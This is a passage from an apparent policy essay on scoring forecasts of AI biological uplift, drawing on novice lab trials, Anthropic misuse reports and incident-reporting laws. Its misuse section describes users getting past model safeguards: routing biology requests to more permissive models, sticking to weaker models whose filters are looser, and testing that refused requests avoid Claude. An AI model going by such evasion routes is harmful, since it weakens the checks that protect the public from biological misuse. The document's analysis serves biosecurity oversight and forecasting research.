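Some texts will still be dangerous to publish on their opening date, and perhaps for decades afterward. The verifier can place these in escrow with a resolver, a person or small team with the necessary security clearance and no ties to the verifier or the developer. The resolver hashes the file to confirm that it matches the entry in the public index. After the closing date, the resolver decides by the agreed rule whether the prediction came true, and publishes only scores.

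Canadian intelligence analysts have had their forecasts scored in roughly this way, though without the hashes. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports but not in the finished ones. Two experts from outside the unit decided which of the forecast events had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90%. The public got overall results and a few examples with sensitive details removed.

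Those results were good. Mandel and Barnes report that 94% of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, and that the average *Brier score* was 0.074. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that the programme that scored Canadian forecasts ran for roughly a decade.

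About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the experts to give a clear yes or no. Mandel and Barnes excluded these from the main result, then included them as partial or unknown outcomes, which raised the average to 0.090. Sealed predictions are especially prone to vagueness because no outsider can object to the wording in advance. The resolver should therefore read each one before the verifier seals it, and send back any that would be impossible to settle.

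With escrow, outsiders can count the entries, and if a text ever becomes safe to release, they can check it against its hash. They have to trust the resolver for the rest, because they can't see whether the resolver judged the outcomes fairly or whether the questions were so easy that anyone would have scored well. A second cleared resolver could re-score a random sample and publish how often the two agree. The resolver could also put the same questions to a few cleared outsiders and publish their average score beside the verifier's. Outsiders would still have to trust people whose work they can't check, but those people would have less reason than the verifier to make the record look good.

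### How a score gives away the prediction

Even a bare score can reveal a sealed probability. Suppose readers know that entry 14 contains the verifier's probability for P2, and the trial then finds no significant benefit. If the resolver publishes a Brier score of 0.49 for that entry, readers can work out that the secret probability was 70%, because 0.7 squared is 0.49. Scores can also reveal a secret outcome. If a verifier publicly gives a 90% chance of some result in a classified trial, a score of 0.01 means that it happened and 0.81 means that it didn't.

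Averages are safer, unless the resolver updates them after every prediction. Suppose the average score is 0.10 after nine predictions and 0.17 after ten. The total rose from 0.90 to 1.70, so the tenth prediction scored about 0.80, and the verifier must have been around 90% confident and wrong. Bricman found the same weakness in tests that report only how many answers are right. An attacker can change one answer, resubmit the test and see whether the count drops.

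The resolver can make this much harder by scoring sealed predictions in batches of, say, twenty, and publishing one rounded average per batch with no breakdown by model or subject. Adding random noise to the average would hide more, but one prediction can shift an average of twenty by up to 0.05, and noise large enough to hide that shift would also blur differences that size between a good verifier and a mediocre one.

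Scoring sealed predictions in batches is also slow. A verifier that seals three predictions a year would wait nearly seven years for its first score. It should therefore publish whatever it safely can. Where only the percentage is sensitive, it should seal the percentage and publish the question.

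## Uplift trials as the test of a prediction

The most direct test of a registered prediction about how much AI helps novices is an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares people given an AI system with people not given one. Forecasters have clearly made numerical predictions about a laboratory uplift trial and then seen its results only once, with Active Site's 2025 trial of novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the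 filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so many of these "novices" had studied science.

### What the trial found

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

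The secondary results suggest that AI may be of some help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives separate success rates for the three core tasks, a warm-up and an extension. The AI group did better on four of the five: cell culture (69% against 55%), virus production (18% against 12%), measuring RNA (10% against 7%) and the pipetting warm-up (82% against 78%). It did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%).

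The cell culture gap was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the sessions, the gap was wider (80% versus 63%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested each task separately in two sets of participants and did not correct for the number of tests, so one significant result out of several is only mild evidence.

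After seeing the results, they added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. When the team broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the paper's count, or 16 of 17 in Active Site's summary.

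A verifier could therefore defend a prediction of "some help" by citing the cells and the steps, or a prediction of "no help" by citing the primary endpoint.

### What the forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares the result for the primary endpoint with their median forecasts, as reported by Parry and colleagues. It also includes the rates Active Site's team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit, since these were in effect a forecast too.

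| | Internet only | With AI | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI, and the virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates.

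The statistical evidence that forecasting skill beats subject knowledge is weak. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the difference had a p-value of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet group. For superforecasters against all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. They also bootstrapped the results, redrawing the sample of forecasters many times at random. The superforecasters came out lowest, the biosecurity experts next and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the draws, so the order is probably real but far from certain. The forecasters were also all predicting a single trial. If its novices had turned out to be unusually able, the virologists might have looked like the best forecasters of the three groups.

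The ranking also depends on whether the forecasts are scored on the two groups' rates or on the ratio between them. The virologists overestimated both rates by so much that much of the error cancels out when one is divided by the other. Their ratio of 1.3 is closer to the observed 0.8 than the superforecasters' 2.0. These ratios come from group medians, so individual virologists may have expected quite different ratios. Uplift is a comparison, which is a reason to score the ratio, but there is an equally good case for scoring the rates, so a verifier has to choose before the result is out.

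To see whether the result changed forecasters' views of the danger, Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the original 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 respondents with the most accurate forecasts, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, moved from 0.18% to 0.10%.

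These are small revisions for a result that surprised most of the forecasters. They did treat the trial as relevant, since their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished. But that fivefold uplift in the laboratory only roughly doubled their estimate, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many things that no trial of novices measures. A verifier that predicts such a trial correctly has shown something about only one of the many steps that lead to an outbreak.

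### What a trial of 153 people can detect

The headline result, "no significant difference", is a poor way to settle a prediction such as P2, in which the invented verifier gives a 30% chance that a repeat trial will find a significant benefit. Whether a difference is significant depends heavily on the size of the trial.

A trial's *power* is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Active Site's team designed the trial to have 90% power if 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finished, which required about 75 people per group. The actual rates were far lower, and with so few finishers the trial could miss quite large effects.

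The power for another pair of rates is the total probability, under those rates, of every combination of finisher counts in the two groups that would be significant on the trial's test. The trial used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts and tests only for a benefit from AI. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 of its 77 members (17%) to finish for a significant result. Twelve finishers (16%) would not have been enough, even though that is well over double the internet group's rate. The 18–20% given earlier for a repeat applies to a two-sided test, which also tests whether AI makes people do worse.

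On this calculation, the trial had about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant benefit if the median forecasts of 12% and 27% were exactly right, and less than a one-in-three chance if AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated after the trial that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need more than 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

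If the true success rates had been 8% and 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the trial would have had only about a 35% chance of finding a significant benefit. The most likely report would have been "no significant difference", even though AI had doubled the novices' success. If the virologists' predictions of 30% and 40% had been correct, the trial would have led to the same report about 70% of the time. Someone who believed that AI doubled success and someone who believed it did nothing should both have bet on a null result, so the null result is weak evidence about which of them was right. Worse, a verifier that tends to predict "no significant uplift" will be right more often when the trials are small.

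Reporting an estimate with its range separates the forecasts much better than reporting "no significant difference". A standard 95% interval around the AI group's 5.2% runs from about 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% is outside that interval, and the median forecast of 27% is far outside it. The interval around the internet group's 6.6% is about 3% to 14%, which includes the superforecasters' 8% and the overall median of 12% but not the virologists' 30%.

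The verifier should also specify whether it is predicting a gap or a ratio, because the same trial can contradict one and not the other. The forecasters' overall medians differed by 15 percentage points, which is well outside the trial's rough 95% interval for the gap, about −10 to +7 points. But the same medians imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

P1, the invented verifier's 80% range for the share of the AI group that finishes, is therefore a much better prediction than P2, but its range could still be too narrow. Even a verifier that knew the true completion rate was 7% would need a range of about 4–10%, or three to eight finishers out of 77 people, to be right 80% of the time, because chance affects how many people finish. A real verifier doesn't know the true rate, so its range should be even wider.

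### Rereading the result

People can also change their minds about what a published result means. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the 2025 trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where participants had failed at assembling DNA.

Before the bench work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list and choose a suitable way to join them. This part is purely computational, so one might expect a language model to be good at it. In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to finish the task. It looked as though the models had given good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to use it.

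But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people, not 56, who could have succeeded at the hands-on part. Twelve of the 29 did, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

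Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 44 failed at the bench according to the original coding, but only 17 did according to the recoding. The other 31 had gone wrong before the bench work could have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 31 might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, a verifier that predicted in 2025 that "most failures will come from lack of hands-on skill" would have looked right in February 2026 and probably wrong in November.

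The reanalysis did not change the primary endpoint. Four of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. A prediction of those figures would get the same score before and after the reanalysis, because the recoding affects only the reasons people failed.

The reanalysis may well be right about the reasons, even though it favours a view that RAND had already published: Brent and McKelvey argued in 2025 that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge. But that overlap is a good reason not to let a body with predictions at stake resolve them by its own later reading of the data. A prediction should fix in advance the endpoint, the version of the data and the date on which it resolves. For P1 the wording could be "the share given in the trial's first public report, with any corrections that the trial's authors publish within 90 days". Later reanalyses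 can go into a note beside the score. Under this rule, a prediction will occasionally be scored against a figure that turns out to be wrong, but without it the body could revise its record whenever someone found a more flattering way to count.

An endpoint can also change before the result is out. After the laboratory work had ended, but before anyone had matched results to groups, Active Site's team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because it had given participants too little material for the original mark to be realistic. The team also replaced its planned statistical test, which was unsuited to so few finishers. It declared both changes, and both look sensible, but anyone who had predicted how many people would reach the original mark now faced an easier one. Forecasters should specify whether their predictions follow amendments that the trial team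 makes before it sees the results by group.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the 2025 participants, and they suggest that future trials with better models "could find greater uplift". Because of the word "could", no trial result would contradict this prediction. SecureBio and RAND have read the transcripts, so they are unusually well placed to make a numerical forecast. A range for the AI group's completion rate in a 2026 repeat of the trial would be enough.

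### Another study, another answer

A different trial of novices had a seemingly opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer (*in silico*) instead of in a laboratory. Across eight sets of problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets that experts had tried.

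The results of the two trials probably differ because it is much easier to get help answering a question about an experiment than to get help making the experiment work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets the two studies this way. Better models can't explain the difference, because participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

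The computer-based study also has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with and without AI from task to task. Another 47, who had studied science and could program, typically did one long task each. A few participants found some of the published questions online. These problems probably don't explain the whole effect, because the interval is well above 1, but they make the estimate of 4.16 less reliable than it looks.

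Suppose a verifier had written in early 2025 that "this year's models will substantially help novices with biology". Zhang and colleagues' result would make the prediction right, while the Active Site trial would make it look wrong, or at best unproven. A verifier free to choose the evidence afterwards could also pick from other studies. The same review cites an OpenAI study of 100 people with GPT-4 that found at most a mild, non-significant uplift, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. These results can all be true, but the verifier didn't specify which kind of help the prediction meant, and only a resolution source named in advance would have settled that.

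A laboratory trial is the better test of a claim about what novices can physically make, while a computer-based trial is the better test of a claim about planning or design. A verifier that makes both claims should register a prediction for each and not count a success on one as a success on the other.

Verifiers usually have ties to the trials that could settle their predictions. Seven of the computer-based study's 19 authors work at SecureBio, whose Virology Capabilities Test was one of the eight problem sets. Hong and colleagues thank teams at SecureBio and RAND for helping to design and run the laboratory trial, and a SecureBio researcher sat on its adjudication committee. Such ties are hard to avoid in so small a field, and the committee did not know who was in which group. But a verifier should declare any part it played in a resolution source.

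### Waiting for a repeat

Two of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected are still open. The medians were 7% for the AI group in a 2026 repeat and 11% for a repeat in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, the result would fall in that band only if exactly five people finished, which would happen about 18% of the time if the true rate were 7%. A repeat of the same size could show that the forecasters as a group were badly wrong about newer models, but could hardly show which forecaster was best.

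No repeat of the trial appears to have published results by the start of December 2026, though Active Site has said it is committed to running one. The developer Reflection is also running wet-lab trials, which its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as at an early stage. Reflection has published a small trial in which novices wrote plans on paper, some with its Beam model and some with a rival model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower. This trial can't settle a forecast about laboratory work. It also doesn't measure uplift over internet access alone, because the comparison group had another AI system.

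Cost only partly explains the wait. In an essay for METR, a member of the 2025 trial's team puts its cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of building some of the leading biology benchmarks (an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench). The essay describes the need for skilled staff as the bigger obstacle, since the trial took four people's full attention for more than a year. It proposes running trials about twice a year, which would cost about $4 million a year at the 2025 price. Each trial would cover several models, because most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is cheap.

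Even at that pace, the models would keep changing. Developers launched four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was under way. Active Site gave its AI group access to two of them, GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. The paper came out nearly six months later. The published result for the AI group therefore reflects a changing mix of models, most of which had newer rivals by publication.

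A verifier's schedule is far shorter than a trial's. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Eighteen days is long enough to write and register a prediction but not to run an eight-week trial. Any trial that does test the prediction will probably use later models, which is another reason to predict for a class of models. The prediction should also cover trials that add new models halfway through. The simplest rule is to accept whatever mix the trial used, provided that every model available on the first day belonged to the class.

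The void condition needs to be defined as carefully as the prediction. P1 and P2 are void if nobody reports a repeat of the 2025 trial in time, and a strict definition of a repeat would exclude a trial that ran for six weeks instead of eight. The verifier can set limits on such differences, such as at least 60 people per group and a length of six to twelve weeks. Someone with no stake in the score should then decide whether a trial qualifies.

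The registry should also distinguish a trial that was never run from one that was run but never published. If both void the prediction, a developer that pays for a trial and dislikes the result can void every prediction about it by not publishing. When a qualifying trial is known to have enrolled participants, the registry should mark the prediction "result withheld" and keep it open for as long as the result might appear. Void predictions should stay on the verifier's public list so that readers can see, for example, that a verifier with 40 registered predictions, 36 of them void, has been tested on only four.

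Lastly, the verifier can register a companion prediction that can't become void, such as a 40% chance that a qualifying trial will report by the end of 2027. Readers can use it to judge how likely P1 and P2 are ever to be scored, though not how well the verifier understands biology.

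## Misuse reports and biological incidents as the test of a prediction

While it waits for a laboratory trial, a verifier can also make predictions about what people do with AI systems in the real world. The evidence for settling these predictions comes mostly from *misuse reports*, which are accounts that developers or governments publish of attempts to use AI systems for harm. These reports describe people pursuing their own aims, rather than volunteers working on tasks that experimenters chose. But developers and governments don't write them to score verifiers, so a verifier has to word its predictions carefully if a report is to settle them.

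Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, gives the fullest public account of biological misuse so far. It describes five biological cases among the activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, much of which was in other fields such as hacking and fraud. Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared this kind of evidence before.

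In one case, a platform let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic began investigating after its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with only Anthropic's weakest Claude models, because the filters on the stronger ones block that kind of work. A customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The other two cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes whose work had both medical and harmful uses.

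Anthropic describes these people as working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withholds their names, institutions and countries. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

### What the report could settle

Suppose a verifier had registered five predictions in January 2026, all closing at the end of the year.

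| Prediction | Does the September report settle it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a misuse report that includes a biological case | Yes, it came true |
| Anthropic will ban accounts whose users did biological work of concern | Yes, it came true |
| Anthropic will find at least ten such cases | No, because Anthropic published only examples |
| Someone will ask Claude for help in order to make a weapon | No, because Anthropic makes no claim about what the users intended |
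| Someone will get further towards a weapon with Claude than they could have without it | No, because there is nobody to compare them with |

The two predictions that came true are mostly about Anthropic's conduct. It had already published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025, so another one was very likely. Whether the next one would include biology was harder to predict. The August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), highlighted an extortion scheme, fraudulent job applications from North Korea and the sale of ransomware. Now that Anthropic has published biological cases once, predicting that it will do so again takes much less skill.

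In the last two cases, Anthropic says it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, not for the biology. If these were the only cases, people could dispute whether they fulfilled P3, the invented verifier's 80% prediction that a developer will report banning an account "over" biological work. A better wording would count any ban that a developer describes in a report on biological misuse, whatever the official reason.

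Events also become public only after a delay. Anthropic banned accounts in at least three of the cases in May but published nothing about them until September. A prediction that closed on 30 June would have been true, but a scorer would have marked it false. The verifier can avoid this by predicting what developers will publish by the closing date, or by allowing another six months for reports of events that happened before it.

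Anthropic offers only its own estimate of whether AI made a difference. It thinks the researcher who exchanged thousands of messages got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the grant case, Claude did much of the writing in an hour, but a working scientist could presumably have written an application without it, so Claude may have saved time without giving the user any new ability.

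A prediction should name the report itself as its resolution source, because press accounts can change the result. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 or so research efforts as potentially concerning. If a verifier had predicted that the search would find at least 20 efforts of concern, a reader of Scripps News would think the prediction was true. But Anthropic called most of the 35 ordinary science, which leaves at most 17. CBS News writes that Anthropic said it "can't" assert that the scientists intended harm, where Anthropic wrote "do not". The changed word implies that Anthropic lacks the evidence, whereas the original wording leaves open that it has evidence it prefers to keep private.

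### Why the count can change when misuse doesn't

The number of biological cases depends on several things besides how many people are misusing AI, so even if a verifier correctly predicts a rise, its warnings may not have been right.

What a developer finds depends partly on how hard it looks. The figure of 35 came from a single search of one group of users, and a search of 60 days or of all biologists would have given a different figure. Developers also can't see some activity. The platform in the first case sent its traffic through a service that doesn't retain data, which hid the content from Anthropic.

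Developers could measure how much misuse they miss by planting harmless test accounts that imitate it. If investigators catch 14 of 20 planted accounts and also find 35 real cases, there are probably about 50 real cases in total. This estimate assumes that real offenders are as easy to catch as the planted accounts, but people with a strong reason to hide are probably harder to catch.

The developer also chooses what to publish and when. Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over safety concerns. There is no evidence that either affected the report. But a company with different plans might have published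 two cases, or none, after the same misuse.

Safeguards can raise or lower the number of known cases. A stricter filter blocks more requests, and each block can alert an investigator, so the count may rise even if no more people are trying. Stricter filters may also deter people, or keep them away from the models a prediction covers. None of the biological cases involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. That could mean the restrictions on those models work, that few people with bad intentions could get access, or that cases exist but nobody has found them yet.

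Finally, users can move to other models. Anthropic reports that the platform's operator regained access within days of the bans and changed its software to send biology requests to more permissive models. The operator also wrote a test to check that requests Claude normally refuses were not sent to Claude. People can also download open models and run them on their own computers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that this use falls outside any regulatory regime. It would also be missing from every developer's count. If Anthropic reports fewer cases next year, the drop may therefore reflect a move to other models rather than less misuse.

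A better prediction would be about the result of a search that the developer has promised to repeat with the same kinds of user, number of days and definition of concern. Anthropic has done something closer to this for hacking, in another report that analysed 832 accounts it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A yearly biological figure would still reflect changes in safeguards and users moving to other models, but it would not depend on which cases the company found interesting.

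### Incident-reporting laws

Laws can require developers to report some incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

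The law's definition of an incident leaves out nearly everything in a misuse report. For biological misuse, an incident counts only if harm has already resulted from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, which is similar to the comparison used to measure uplift. Anthropic describes no such harm in its five cases, so it would not have had to report them.

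The public will see little of what developers report, because individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). According to CalMatters (2025), the yearly reports will be anonymised, so they could settle a prediction about frontier models in general but are unlikely to settle one about a named model. The basis of the reports might also change, since the Office can decide that a federal reporting standard is enough to meet the state's requirements (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

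California's law may be more useful for testing predictions about what developers will disclose. Whenever a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also explain any redactions as far as secrecy allows. A verifier could predict whether the next model's report will mention an outside biological assessment, and anyone could check that prediction within months.

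The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act sets deadlines for the first report, such as 10 days after a developer learns that its model was involved in a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. One death is enough to require a report, so the threshold is much lower than California's. But neither the Act nor the code requires anyone to publish the reports, so for now they are of little use to an outside scorer.

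New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

For biological misuse, all of these duties depend on harm that has already happened, so the official count should be zero in most years. An official zero is still more useful than no count for scoring a prediction like P4, the invented verifier's 3% chance that a government will attribute an attempted attack to AI help. A duty to report blocked attempts and bans, using one definition for every developer, would supply far more data, but none of the three laws appears to include one.

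### The survey of epidemic risk

The most feared harm is an epidemic, and a 2025 survey shows how hard it is to score forecasts of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

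The Institute asked experts and generalists for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then described thirteen things that LLMs might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the forecast by about as much, and the generalists' answers were similar.

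The Institute also asked experts when these capabilities would arrive, and most thought it would be between 2030 and 2040. The Institute and SecureBio then compared OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists and found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average for individual expert virologists, and beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. The Institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

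So the forecasts of dates could be scored, and most respondents were wrong by at least five years. Nobody had yet run the comparison, and the models may already have been close, so some of the error may have come from ignorance of the present rather than bad forecasting. A verifier that had tested the models privately would have had a large advantage. It could have registered an early date and shown within months that its access was useful.

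The missed dates don't show whether 0.3% or 1.5% was a good estimate of the risk, because someone can underestimate the pace of AI progress and still be right about how often people cause epidemics. But the respondents' own answers should make them doubt the lower figure. Most of them gave their baseline for 2028 while believing that the virology result was years away. Once that result arrived, the relevant forecast was their conditional one, which was five times as high.

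The Institute questioned a later group, the forecasters of Active Site's laboratory trial, after the o3 result. They also started from a median of 0.3%, not the higher figure, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028. The two groups were mostly different people, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves, but at least one group must have been badly wrong about what the virology result meant. Parry and colleagues found that the later group's forecasts converged after its members had seen the trial's results and each other's answers, but agreement of that kind is not much evidence that the forecasts were right.

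### Two hundred and fifty quiet years

Waiting for events won't soon show which forecast is more accurate. Suppose one verifier puts the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, and that the risk stays the same every year. The first forecast implies a 97.0% chance (0.997¹⁰) of ten years without an epidemic, and the second implies an 86.0% chance (0.985¹⁰). Ten such years would favour the lower forecast by only 97.0 to 86.0, or about 1.13 to 1. A reader who began by thinking the two verifiers equally likely to be right would then be about 53% confident in the first.

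Each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 250 quiet years in a row. The survey's question covered only 2028, so a quiet 2028 will move the odds by about 1%. Asking the same question every month would make the verifier's record look longer but add no evidence.

An epidemic would be more informative, favouring the higher forecast by five to one in the year it happened. But even if the true risk is 1.5% a year, there is only a 14% chance of an epidemic within ten years. People would also have to agree that humans had caused it. Governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and showing that an AI system had helped would be harder.

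The same fivefold disagreement is much easier to test when the events are common, which is why counting misuse cases is attractive even though other factors also affect the count. Suppose one verifier expects two cases of serious misuse a year and another expects ten, and that cases occur independently. Three cases in a year would favour the lower forecast by about 24 to 1. Five cases would favour neither, but another year or two of counting would probably settle it.

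### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts to the forecasts. Suppose a verifier reads a developer's withheld results and gives a 40% chance that the developer will report a serious biological misuse case within a year. Alarmed, the developer tightens its filters, and no case occurs. A second verifier had put the chance at 5%, which prompted no action. The second verifier gets the better score, although the first may have prevented the harm.

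A verifier that expects to lose points for every useful warning has a reason to give fewer warnings. If a verifier instead calls the risk small, a developer may relax its filters in response, and misuse may then rise and prove the reassurance wrong.

Developers act on uncertain evidence. Anthropic says that it can no longer rule out that its models could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it put stronger restrictions on recent models as a precaution. If an outside verifier had raised the same worry beforehand, a year without misuse reports or biological incidents under the new restrictions would not show that the worry was mistaken.

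The verifier can partly protect itself by making its prediction conditional on the safeguards. It might register 40% if the developer keeps its current filters all year, and 10% if the developer adds restrictions on biology for most users by the end of March. Only the prediction whose condition is met counts. The first verifier would then be scored on its 10%.

The Institute's survey used conditions of this kind. When the experts imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast of an epidemic in 2028 was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also proprietary, AI companies adopted protections against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Governments would have to restrict open models to meet the first of these added conditions. A world with good protections but no legal screening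 would match neither forecast. Conditions with several parts are realistic, but they make it more likely that no forecast can be scored.

A conditional prediction also can't show how much the safeguards helped. In the example, the verifier claims that they cut the risk from 40% to 10%, but nobody can observe the same year both with and without them. Comparing developers that tightened their filters with those that didn't may be misleading, because a company is more likely to tighten them if it has seen signs of trouble. Its users might then cause more incidents than another company's even if the filters work. The registry can at least record what the developer did after a warning, so that a reader who sees a poor score can also see whether the developer acted on the forecast.

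Predictions about uplift trials mostly avoid this problem. Researchers can run a trial with the safeguards off, as Active Site did, so new filters on the public version would not change how well the volunteers do. If an attestation were alarming enough, the organisers could still decide that the trial was too dangerous to run, and the prediction would then be void.

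## Scoring rules and how they can be gamed

Suppose that by the end of 2027 a repeat of the wet-lab trial has found no significant benefit from AI, a developer has reported banning an account over dangerous biological work, and no government has blamed AI for an attempted attack. The invented verifier had given a 30% chance of a significant benefit (P2), 80% of a reported ban (P3) and 3% of a government blaming AI (P4). All three forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but so were forecasts of 49%, 51% and 49%. A *scoring rule* distinguishes the two records by calculating a number from each stated probability and its outcome.

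### Scoring a probability

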